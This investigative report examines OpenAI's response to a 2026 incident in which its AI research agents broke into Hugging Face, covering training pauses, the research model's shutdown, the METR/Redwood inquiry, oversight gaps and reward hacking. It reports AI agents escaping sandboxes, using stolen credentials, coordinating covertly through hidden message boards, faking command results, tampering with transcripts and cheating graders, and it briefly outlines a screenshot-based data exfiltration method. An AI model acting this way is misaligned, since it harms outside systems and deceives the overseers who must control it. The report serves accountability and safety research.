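OpenAI has not said when the two weeks began. It did not know about its role in the breach until July 20, so they probably did not start before then. It wrote about them in the past tense on August 18, so they had started by August 4. If the two weeks were the pause Altman mentioned on a podcast released on July 28, they had started by that date and ended by August 11.

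OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. On August 26, it wrote that the run was still on hold while staff ran smaller training jobs and gathered more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run two days later. OpenAI said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but did not say what had changed since August 26. It is unclear whether the run had begun before the breach, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August and "restarted" in September. The run appears to have been for future versions of Astra, not the one OpenAI was about to release.

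The restrictions on Astra began separately. On the night of August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Work that met them could continue. On August 18, "a significant number" of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

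OpenAI told reporters in August that other research and its work for customers had continued, according to Forlini. The company's statements do not mention pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, so OpenAI may have continued it throughout.

OpenAI wrote that the slowdown brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the expense is permanent, because OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of every RL run and evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. The monitoring also makes further stoppages more likely, because OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

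### What Altman meant by "We paused training"

Altman made the remark to Patrick O'Shaughnessy, the host of *Invest Like the Best*. They spent about three minutes on Hugging Face in a conversation that also covered data centers, a new chip and open-source competitors. Altman called the breach "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident". After saying that OpenAI had paused training, he talked about how hard it is to secure sandboxes, and then said the company might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. This was a change from 2023, when, as Forkast recalled, he dismissed an open letter calling for a pause as "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

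He did not say which training he meant. He was probably talking about the wider pause, although he may have had the research model in mind too. The reason he gave fits the wider pause better, because weak sandboxes are a problem for every model that trains in them, and OpenAI gave much the same reason in August for pausing RL training on its future products. "Paused" would also be an odd word for a model that he was about to call permanently deactivated. Forkast took him to mean training on the research model, all of which OpenAI had stopped by July 25, three days before the podcast came out.

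### When the public found out

On July 21, OpenAI wrote that it had imposed strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", which indicated that research had slowed but not that the company had stopped whole classes of research runs. OpenAI first said that plainly four weeks later.

The podcast followed on July 28, and OpenAI staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. The two-week pause was either still in force that day or had only just ended. Forlini's account of the talk covers how the agents had cooperated through a hidden message board and does not mention a pause.

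OpenAI disclosed the restrictions on Astra much more quickly, within a day of reaching its conclusion about the model. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

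The August 18 post described the two-week pause only after it was over. Some coverage made the pause sound current, such as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), whose headline is in the present tense. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) was more accurate, since OpenAI was still holding back the largest run and many Astra jobs. Commenters in the online discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* noticed the easily missed word "some" in Altman's post on X, which said OpenAI would "pause some frontier RL training".

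Nolan had asked whether OpenAI had "quietly" hit pause. "Quietly" was mostly fair for July. Altman had mentioned a pause in public but gave no scope or dates, and OpenAI published nothing in writing about it until August 18. The word does not fit the Astra restrictions, which OpenAI announced almost as soon as it had decided on them.

By August, OpenAI was presenting the slowdown as a policy. It used the word "pacing" in the title of its post, echoing the July 28 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the letter, as had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Forlini, Pachocki told reporters on August 18 that AI companies and governments needed ways to coordinate such slowdowns. OpenAI's own pause involved no such coordination; it applied only to OpenAI, which also decided when it would end.

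### Two reasons for slowing down

OpenAI gave two main reasons for slowing down. The breach had shown that its sandboxes could not contain its models, and tests of Astra suggested that an upcoming model might be able to break into well-defended systems on its own. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the breach, but better isolation and monitoring would help with both problems.

The dates largely show which problem led to each stoppage. OpenAI paused research inference immediately after the breach. The two-week RL pause had begun by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6, so the Astra results are very unlikely to have caused it. The August 7 restrictions were a response to those results. Both problems contributed to the hold on the largest RL run. OpenAI listed the delay to its frontier RL runs as part of its response to the breach, and it also wanted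 stronger safeguards before training future versions of Astra.

According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters on August 18 that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the breach had underlined the urgency. This remark is puzzling because OpenAI wrote in a post published the same day that it had paused inference "immediately following" the incident. On September 1, it said it had paused frontier training for two weeks after the incident to harden its infrastructure.

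The two accounts are compatible if "not a direct reaction" referred only to the safeguards. OpenAI had monitored many of its agents before July, and it says it was already developing many of its alignment methods. Some of the new rules also apply specifically to Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported a milder claim that is easier to accept, that the measures were "not simply a reaction" to the breach. But "not a direct reaction" would be wrong as a description of the July stoppages.

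### What the Critical threshold requires

OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to tracking dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model rated High could make existing dangers significantly worse, while a Critical model could create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". The framework is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

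A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", meaning well-defended ones.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so the requirement covers internal research models. Until it has specified safeguards for a Critical model, it must "halt further development".

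The wording gives OpenAI some leeway, because specifying a safeguard is easier than building one. The requirement to have adequate safeguards during development removes much of that leeway, but OpenAI still decides what is adequate. When it updated the framework, OpenAI explained that an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees the process.

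OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It seems to have reasoned that any work that met its new, stricter controls could continue. Critics could fairly say this falls short of the halt the policy appears to promise. But as of August 7, OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, so it restricted the model before the policy strictly required it to.

In further tests that month, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, Astra took over a well-defended browser when the browser opened a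 file, then escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

In a September 1 post, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It had first announced 25 days earlier that the rating was possible.

OpenAI can also change its commitment to halt. Anthropic had made a comparable promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February 2026, as Axios noted. OpenAI said on August 18 that it was rewriting its own framework.

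### Whether the research model was Critical

OpenAI described Astra as "the first model we are designating at this level", so it had not given the research model that rating. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had argued in July that the research model appeared to qualify for it.

OpenAI's own technical report later strengthened their case. In it, OpenAI wrote that the breach showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", wording very close to the framework's "hardened targets". The agents had found several previously unknown flaws in both Artifactory and Hugging Face's software. They had been instructed to solve ExploitGym tasks and came up with the plan to attack Hugging Face themselves.

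Some of their methods were also novel. In one case, an agent put a small program inside a very long web address and sent the address to a public service that takes screenshots of web pages. The service's browser ran the program, which fetched data from Hugging Face and displayed it on the page. The agent then read the data off the screenshot.

There are reasonable arguments on the other side. The framework is about what a model can do, and in this case hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries over several days. They also relied on passwords and keys that other people had left exposed online. Finding flaws of every severity in many critical systems is a higher bar than breaking into one company. When agents broke out of a container on OpenAI's network on July 19, for instance, they adapted a published attack on Linux, whereas Astra later found its own flaws in an operating system. Escaping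 a sandbox is also not enough by itself, since OpenAI's framework lists the danger of models bypassing sandboxes and monitoring under High.

These arguments are stronger against the claim that the research model could find flaws of every kind than against the claim that it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack, and either ability would be enough. Hugging Face was a real target, and OpenAI itself called it hardened. The best reply is that a large group carried out the attack, but most of the group were copies of the same model, and OpenAI had launched them.

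OpenAI did not make that reply in public. On July 28 it said it would take its completed review to its safety committees under the framework. Two days later, Nolan reported that the company had neither confirmed nor denied that its models met the threshold. OpenAI does not appear to have explained since then why the research model did not meet it.

The rating would have changed little for the research model after July 25, because OpenAI had already stopped all training and inference on it. A rating would have mattered more in June, when agents running on the model were using stolen administrator access. But OpenAI was running ExploitGym partly to find out how dangerous its models were, so a rating that depended on the results could not have protected anyone during the test.

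### The pause disclosed on July 20

Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. That may be true of training, but the company had already paused internal use of a model. It disclosed this on July 20, in the post about a long-running model that had escaped its sandbox and published work on GitHub.

About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. The model escaped its sandbox during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox to submit its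 results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in their own.

OpenAI had restored limited access to the model several weeks before July 20, so the public learned about this pause only after it had ended, as it did with the details of the two-week pause in August. But the earlier pause only stopped people inside OpenAI from using one model, while the summer pauses affected many research runs and the training of future products.

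The dates make it very unlikely that the mathematics model was also the one behind the Hugging Face breach. It had produced its result by about May 20, while OpenAI trained the research model in RL runs that began in May and June, and Willison's chronology points to June 11. The two are easy to confuse because both were unreleased and unusually persistent, both got out of sandboxes, and OpenAI published the two accounts a day apart.

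The two models' later histories also differ. On July 20, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious evasion of safeguards since restoring access to the mathematics model several weeks earlier. That statement would hardly fit the research model, whose agents had taken over Artifactory on June 26 and spent much of July breaking into other systems.

The two models could still be related. OpenAI might have made the research model by training the mathematics model further, which would explain why both were so persistent, but it has not said so.

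### Astra's release and the pause in September

OpenAI released Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra. It initially limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more security professionals access later. It also added monitoring that could stop a task if the model seemed to be acting without permission. The argument about July continued after the release. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the Astra announcement, Brockman and his interviewer debated whether OpenAI had taken security seriously before the breach.

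Within weeks, OpenAI paused training again. On September 25 it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it decided to pause training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI systems, said agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this.

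This time the public learned of the pause within two days, while it was still in force. OpenAI gave no date for resuming, but said it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again in future.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the company in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized on September 30. Chen said the known escapes belonged to the cluster of activity in May and June that had led to the Hugging Face breach, and that they involved the same few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. He also said the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety. But his explanation of the escapes does not cover another case of agents reaching the internet without permission,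 the first since OpenAI had taken preventive measures, which the company reported on the day of the interview.

OpenAI had planned to release its next Astra model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on September 28 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI had delayed Astra in August mainly because of how capable it was, but this time the problem was the model's behavior. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that month in the newsletter *AI #195*.

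## What outsiders could check

Outsiders have confirmed much about the breach, but almost nothing about what OpenAI did with the research model afterwards. The breach left traces on computers that OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname in its own logs and recorded cutting off the intruders on July 13. The agents' transcripts also show them losing access at that time. OpenAI also says it worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws in Artifactory, a claim JFrog could deny if it were untrue.

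Switching off a model leaves no such traces outside the company. To check the shutdown, an inspector would need OpenAI's records of which jobs ran after July 25, who opened the stored weights and who holds the keys. Without those records, the evidence for the shutdown and the pauses is what OpenAI has written and its executives have said.

OpenAI's technical report also gives readers little raw material. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report left out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, any code, and the agents' messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's post-mortem included lines of code and evidence from its systems. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objected that OpenAI's report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The employees' reasoning matters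 more for the shutdown because it might show why OpenAI deactivated the model and whether the company considered deleting it. Still, Platformer pointed out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

The main outside check was the investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, which brought the total to six days.

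Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the investigators discovered on their second-to-last day that the agents had tried to manipulate their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended on July 31 as planned, the report would probably have missed this.

METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which Wijk and colleagues estimate was worth about $400,000. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.

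OpenAI gave the outside reviewers a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). For the first two visits, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they got a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

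The investigators then tested whether the larger set of transcripts was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If OpenAI had held back many transcripts, many of the messages would have had no match. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test can't rule out that it carefully removed matching material from each, but nothing suggests that it did.

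The agents may have altered some of the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the cluster that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues thought significant tampering unlikely but could not rule it out. They also found faked command results in about 7% of the transcripts, all small and obvious tests.

Another weakness was that the three investigators could not read everything. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6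 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

### What the agreement left out

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

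The agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the full extent of the security compromise. It also excluded the questions of how training had produced the behavior and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not look into the incidents in May or the intrusion into OpenAI's own network on July 19.

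They were also not supposed to assess whether the breach was part of a broader pattern, although METR had reason to ask. Its Frontier Risk Report in May had documented 44 incidents across major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI deactivated the research model after July 13, so the public would have learned nothing about the shutdown even from complete answers to all seven questions. The same is true of the pauses in training. The questions also did not cover Peter Wildeford's complaint in July that OpenAI had not explained its Critical threshold.

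OpenAI's report and the one by Wijk and colleagues support each other on the events of July 7 to 13, for which the investigators had transcripts, but not on OpenAI's response. The two reports were published on the same day, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI also drew on the investigators' work in writing its own report.

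### OpenAI's right to redact

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the agreement, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote thirty publicly, so they paraphrased some of the others. It also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

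The main protection against misleading cuts was the investigators' statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. This limits how much OpenAI could hide without readers knowing, but the report still lacks the information about training that someone trying to explain the model's behavior would most want.

OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the three knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from giving researchers access. They say these concerns affected some of their judgments in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

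They defend the exercise by saying that early outside access is valuable and that OpenAI was forthcoming. OpenAI answered their questions, supplied more data on request and let them see over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They called this an "excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents.

There is a good case that "independent" is too strong a word here. Plane crash investigators do not need the airline's permission to begin, and the airline cannot edit their findings. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission for nearly everything, and would need it again next time. Still, they reported bluntly that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that many of them recognized it was out of bounds. They also identified a main motive other than stealing answers, which most people had assumed was the reason. The terms seem to have limited which questions the investigators could answer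 more than they softened the findings.

### Investigating a model that nobody can run

Because OpenAI had locked the research model away, the investigators could not run it, and OpenAI says that its own researchers could not either.

On July 28, the day before the agreement, METR published a list of what it thought a full inquiry into the causes of such an incident would need. Readers can compare The Decoder's summary of that list with what the investigators had.

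| What METR said a full inquiry needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | None, because training was out of scope |
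| Ideally, ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see what changes | None |

METR acknowledged that an inquiry on this scale could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The July agreement led to a narrower inquiry.

Locking the model away was a sensible way to contain it, but it also prevented the most direct experiments on why it behaved as it did. A transcript shows what an agent wrote before it joined the attack, but not whether it would have joined if its task had been possible or if its instructions had forbidden it to touch outside systems. To find out, researchers would have to run the model many times, changing one condition at a time, and count how often it attacked.

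Researchers can still run GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, but it is an imperfect substitute for the research model. If the research model's training in persistence and collaboration contributed to the attack, tests on a model with different training could miss that effect.

Ablation tests are even harder, because OpenAI would have to train a new version of the model without some of the original data, and that version might have the same dangerous behavior. Training it would conflict with the shutdown more directly than running the old weights would, since OpenAI had also stopped training on models derived from this one.

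OpenAI could reduce the conflict by having a few researchers run the model for short periods on machines with no network connection while outsiders watch. Its conditions for switching models back on would allow something similar. The case for refusing access was strongest in late July and August, when OpenAI had just learned that it was wrong about how well its sandboxes worked and was still rebuilding them. That case gets weaker as the isolation improves. OpenAI has not said whether security was its only reason for denying access. It cited intellectual property when it redacted details of the model's training, and that concern would also apply to letting outsiders query the model.

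### CrowdStrike and the missing confirmation

OpenAI says it also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, "to validate key findings" and to help identify changes that would reduce future risk. It does not list the findings or say whether they included the shutdown.

Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often hire security firms this way after a breach, partly because it can help keep the firm's work confidential if someone sues. CrowdStrike does not appear to have published its conclusions, so readers don't know the result of the check OpenAI requested.

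According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI told reporters in July that its review also had oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. That committee is part of OpenAI's board, so it could hold managers to account but is not an outside body.

No outside body appears to have confirmed the shutdown or the two-week pause. Diego Areas Munhoz's notes on his conversations with reporters, which thezvi reproduced in *AI #179 Part 2*, are a second record of Altman's remark in Washington and list the rogue model as "deactivated permanently". They make it more certain that Altman said this, but not that it was true. Similarly, a White House official said in August that OpenAI had told the administration about delaying Astra, but this confirms only a conversation about a different model.

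There are still reasons to believe OpenAI's basic account. Many employees would know if the model had kept running, and a false statement would have been risky with state and federal officials already asking questions. OpenAI also volunteered that it had overlooked a checkpoint until July 29, which was awkward to admit. These reasons are strongest for the summer, when the company was under close scrutiny, and much weaker as evidence that it hasn't used the model since.

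According to the same notes, Altman said that federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense" and that he was open to mandatory testing of models before release, though the "right version matters a lot".

### What Congress asked

In the first of the congressional letters covered here, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked Altman on July 31 for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were worried that OpenAI's controls had failed and that the company had not noticed the attack as it happened. They did not ask about the deactivated model or a pause.

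On August 10, Greg Casar, Doris Matsui and 27 other House Democrats, including Ramirez, sent a longer letter. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published the letter's 23 numbered questions and its request that OpenAI release its logs of the incident. The members asked OpenAI to name each model involved and say whether it was using the same versions internally for other purposes. They asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, on what date and who had decided. They also asked whether the company's next model came from the same family.

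One question directly addressed Altman's podcast remark. It asked whether OpenAI had paused training on all its models or "just the prototype that you state has been deactivated", and, if training had resumed, how the company had decided that it was safe. The words "that you state" show that the members recognized the deactivation as OpenAI's claim. But none of the 23 questions asked for proof of it, or asked whether OpenAI had kept the weights or who could authorize using them again.

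The members set a deadline of August 24. OpenAI replied on September 2. By then it had published posts that answered part of the question about training. In its reply, OpenAI said that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" for AI systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The company had already described this work in public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) noted. OpenAI did not provide the logs.

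Automated shutdown could have saved hours on July 19 between the first alert and OpenAI's first steps to stop the test. It would not have helped in the preceding days, when OpenAI had received no alert that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Because it concerns future incidents, it also gave Congress no way to check what had happened to the research model.

Casar called the reply "insufficient" and objected to the investigation's limited scope, according to his office. In a follow-up letter, he wrote that OpenAI had not explained what became of the credentials and data its models took, or said whether it would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself before it had better guardrails. He pointed out that METR itself had left open whether the breach was part of a broader pattern, and asked for full answers by September 15.

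Senator Richard Blumenthal sent separate questions, with answers due on September 24. He argued in a letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026) that OpenAI was making changes that would hinder similar investigations in future, and that this showed the need for mandatory independent audits, which his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require.

### Who could compel an answer

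A company does not have to answer a letter from members of Congress, but state officials have more power. On August 4, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the intrusion. The request may cover the research model's weights, which could count as evidence. If so, deleting them after August 4 would have been hard to defend, so OpenAI has a practical reason to keep the weights of a model it says it has permanently deactivated.

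Alabama went further and issued a subpoena with a September 14 deadline, according to Inzonex's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI*. It is examining whether OpenAI's oversight and safeguards violated state consumer-protection laws. The investigation could in principle obtain the records needed to verify the shutdown, though the state might not publish them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would give the federal government power over such shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. They cited the breach, but Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) found that the posted draft was dated July 13, before anyone had disclosed the breach.

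A bill from Reps. Lieu and Moran would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Companies would also have to report incidents. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in revenue from such technology, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (Politico, 2026).

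In July, an order under the bill would probably have come too late. Hugging Face knew by July 16 that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were, so the government would not have known which company to give the order to. The reporting duty might have helped more if it had covered the takeover of Artifactory in June. On August 6, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). The bill does not appear to have become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

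The European Commission already has some of these powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model from the EU market, as The Next Web noted. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. As of December 5, the investigations were still only a reported plan.

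A recall would have little effect on the research model because OpenAI never put it on the market. Some lawyers also argue that the EU law's research exemption covers this kind of internal testing. If they are right, the Commission could investigate GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold in a safer configuration, but might have no authority over the research model, which did most of the damage.

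## Whether shutting down one model removes the cause

In July 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI warned that reward hacking depends more on how a company trains its models than on any particular model. If he was right, other OpenAI models with similar training should have behaved like the research model, and newer ones should have continued to do so after the shutdown. Most of the evidence since then supports him, although some of it shows that different training or instructions can make reward hacking much rarer.

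### How reward strengthens cheating

RL makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In common versions, the strength of the reinforcement depends on how far an attempt scored above the average for the task. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task that is impossible to do honestly. It fails 995 times, scoring 0, and five times it stumbles on a shortcut that the grader doesn't detect, scoring 1. The average is 0.005, so each of those five attempts is reinforced with a strength of 0.995, and nothing else the model tried is reinforced. The model may cheat ten times in the next round and 50 times in a later one.

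If the model could do the task honestly 60% of the time, the same five shortcuts would each get a push of only about 0.4. Each of the 600 honest successes would get the same push, so the model would mostly learn to do the work. Training on impossible tasks is therefore especially likely to teach a model to cheat.

The habit can carry over to new tasks because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Training strengthens both the particular trick and the steps that led to it, such as searching for weak points when the assigned tools don't work. Those steps can also work on tasks that have little in common with the original.

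*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a September essay by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who saw "reason to believe successful cheating was actually rewarded" in OpenAI's training. A scoring program rewards cheating that it fails to detect, and Bengio thinks this may explain the breach.

### What happened in OpenAI's training runs

After the breach, OpenAI searched millions of records from past training and tests, using automated monitors that read the agents' chains of thought. It found that the models in the Hugging Face attack had been cheating on training tasks in ways the company had not known about.

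One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent used a flaw in this setup to get the original, then submitted it as its own work and earned a high reward. It had wondered whether this was allowed, but its reasoning, as quoted by OpenAI, continued: "We just need solve. Fine."

Another agent, working on a practice social media site, had to make a post show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had far more control over the machine than the task needed, and used that control to change the time directly. The grader rewarded this too. OpenAI says its training runs are so large that it is hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended.

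OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during part of a training run that contributed to the research model. Cheating in general also rose across the runs that contributed to it. Most cheating is simple, like finding an answer on a public website, and OpenAI points out that users sometimes want a model to look for shortcuts.

Agents also learned to contact each other without permission. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, using a collaboration tool it provides. In rare cases, agents without the tool communicated through a shared system. One would leave a note there, often as a memory aid, and another would find it and realize that another agent was using the system. OpenAI believes the behavior spread from the team training, where cooperation had been rewarded. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication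 stayed about the same, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply.

Calvin's argument predicts these increases, but they don't prove that reward caused them. The model was also becoming more capable as it trained, so it may have probed more because it got better at noticing weak points. OpenAI did not report a comparison run in which shortcuts were not rewarded. It wrote only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the research model did in July.

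The resemblance between training and the attack is more persuasive. On May 13, an agent in a training experiment needed a missing file, guessed that it came from Hugging Face, and used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for it. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research job found six more exposed credentials, used them to create a Hugging Face repository, and set up a relay there to reach other websites. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the July intrusion, but agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts to get around missing files two months earlier.

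OpenAI trained the research model while agents had the message board and internet access through Artifactory. It was one of several research models that the company began training in May and June. Some of the others may belong to the family that OpenAI shut down, but any that stayed in use could have learned the same behaviors.

### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI puts more weight on unusual circumstances. It described the breach as "an outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents coincided.

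Before the breach, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agent that set up the main message board had one of these impossible tasks. It concluded that the flaw it was supposed to exploit could not reveal the flag, because the program discarded the only data the flaw affected. It then posted a request for ideas. Wijk and colleagues found that, under the instructions, agents could use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used anything else. An agent with an impossible task therefore had no honest way to pass and no reward for reporting the problem.

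Wijk and colleagues also cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit with the intended flaw. That is well above 22%, so models probably passed some of the impossible tasks by other routes. OpenAI's version of the scorer would have allowed this, because it checked only whether the flag was correct. ExploitGym was a test, so the models were not trained on these scores, but a training task with the same defect would have rewarded them for cheating.

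The attack might never have started if every task had been solvable. Calvin's argument is incomplete without this, because the same model can behave well or badly depending on its task. But impossible tasks were not especially rare at OpenAI. The agents that first misused Artifactory in May had training tasks that required files they could not reach, and OpenAI had not intended those tasks to be impossible either.

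Agents also cooperated without authorization outside hacking tests. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had found close to 30 edits that agents made to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, with links to help each other with tasks. Other researchers traced the same group to text-sharing sites, where the agents had exchanged more than 100 messages, some about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa that did not require breaking into a computer.

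### Why agents continued after finding the flags

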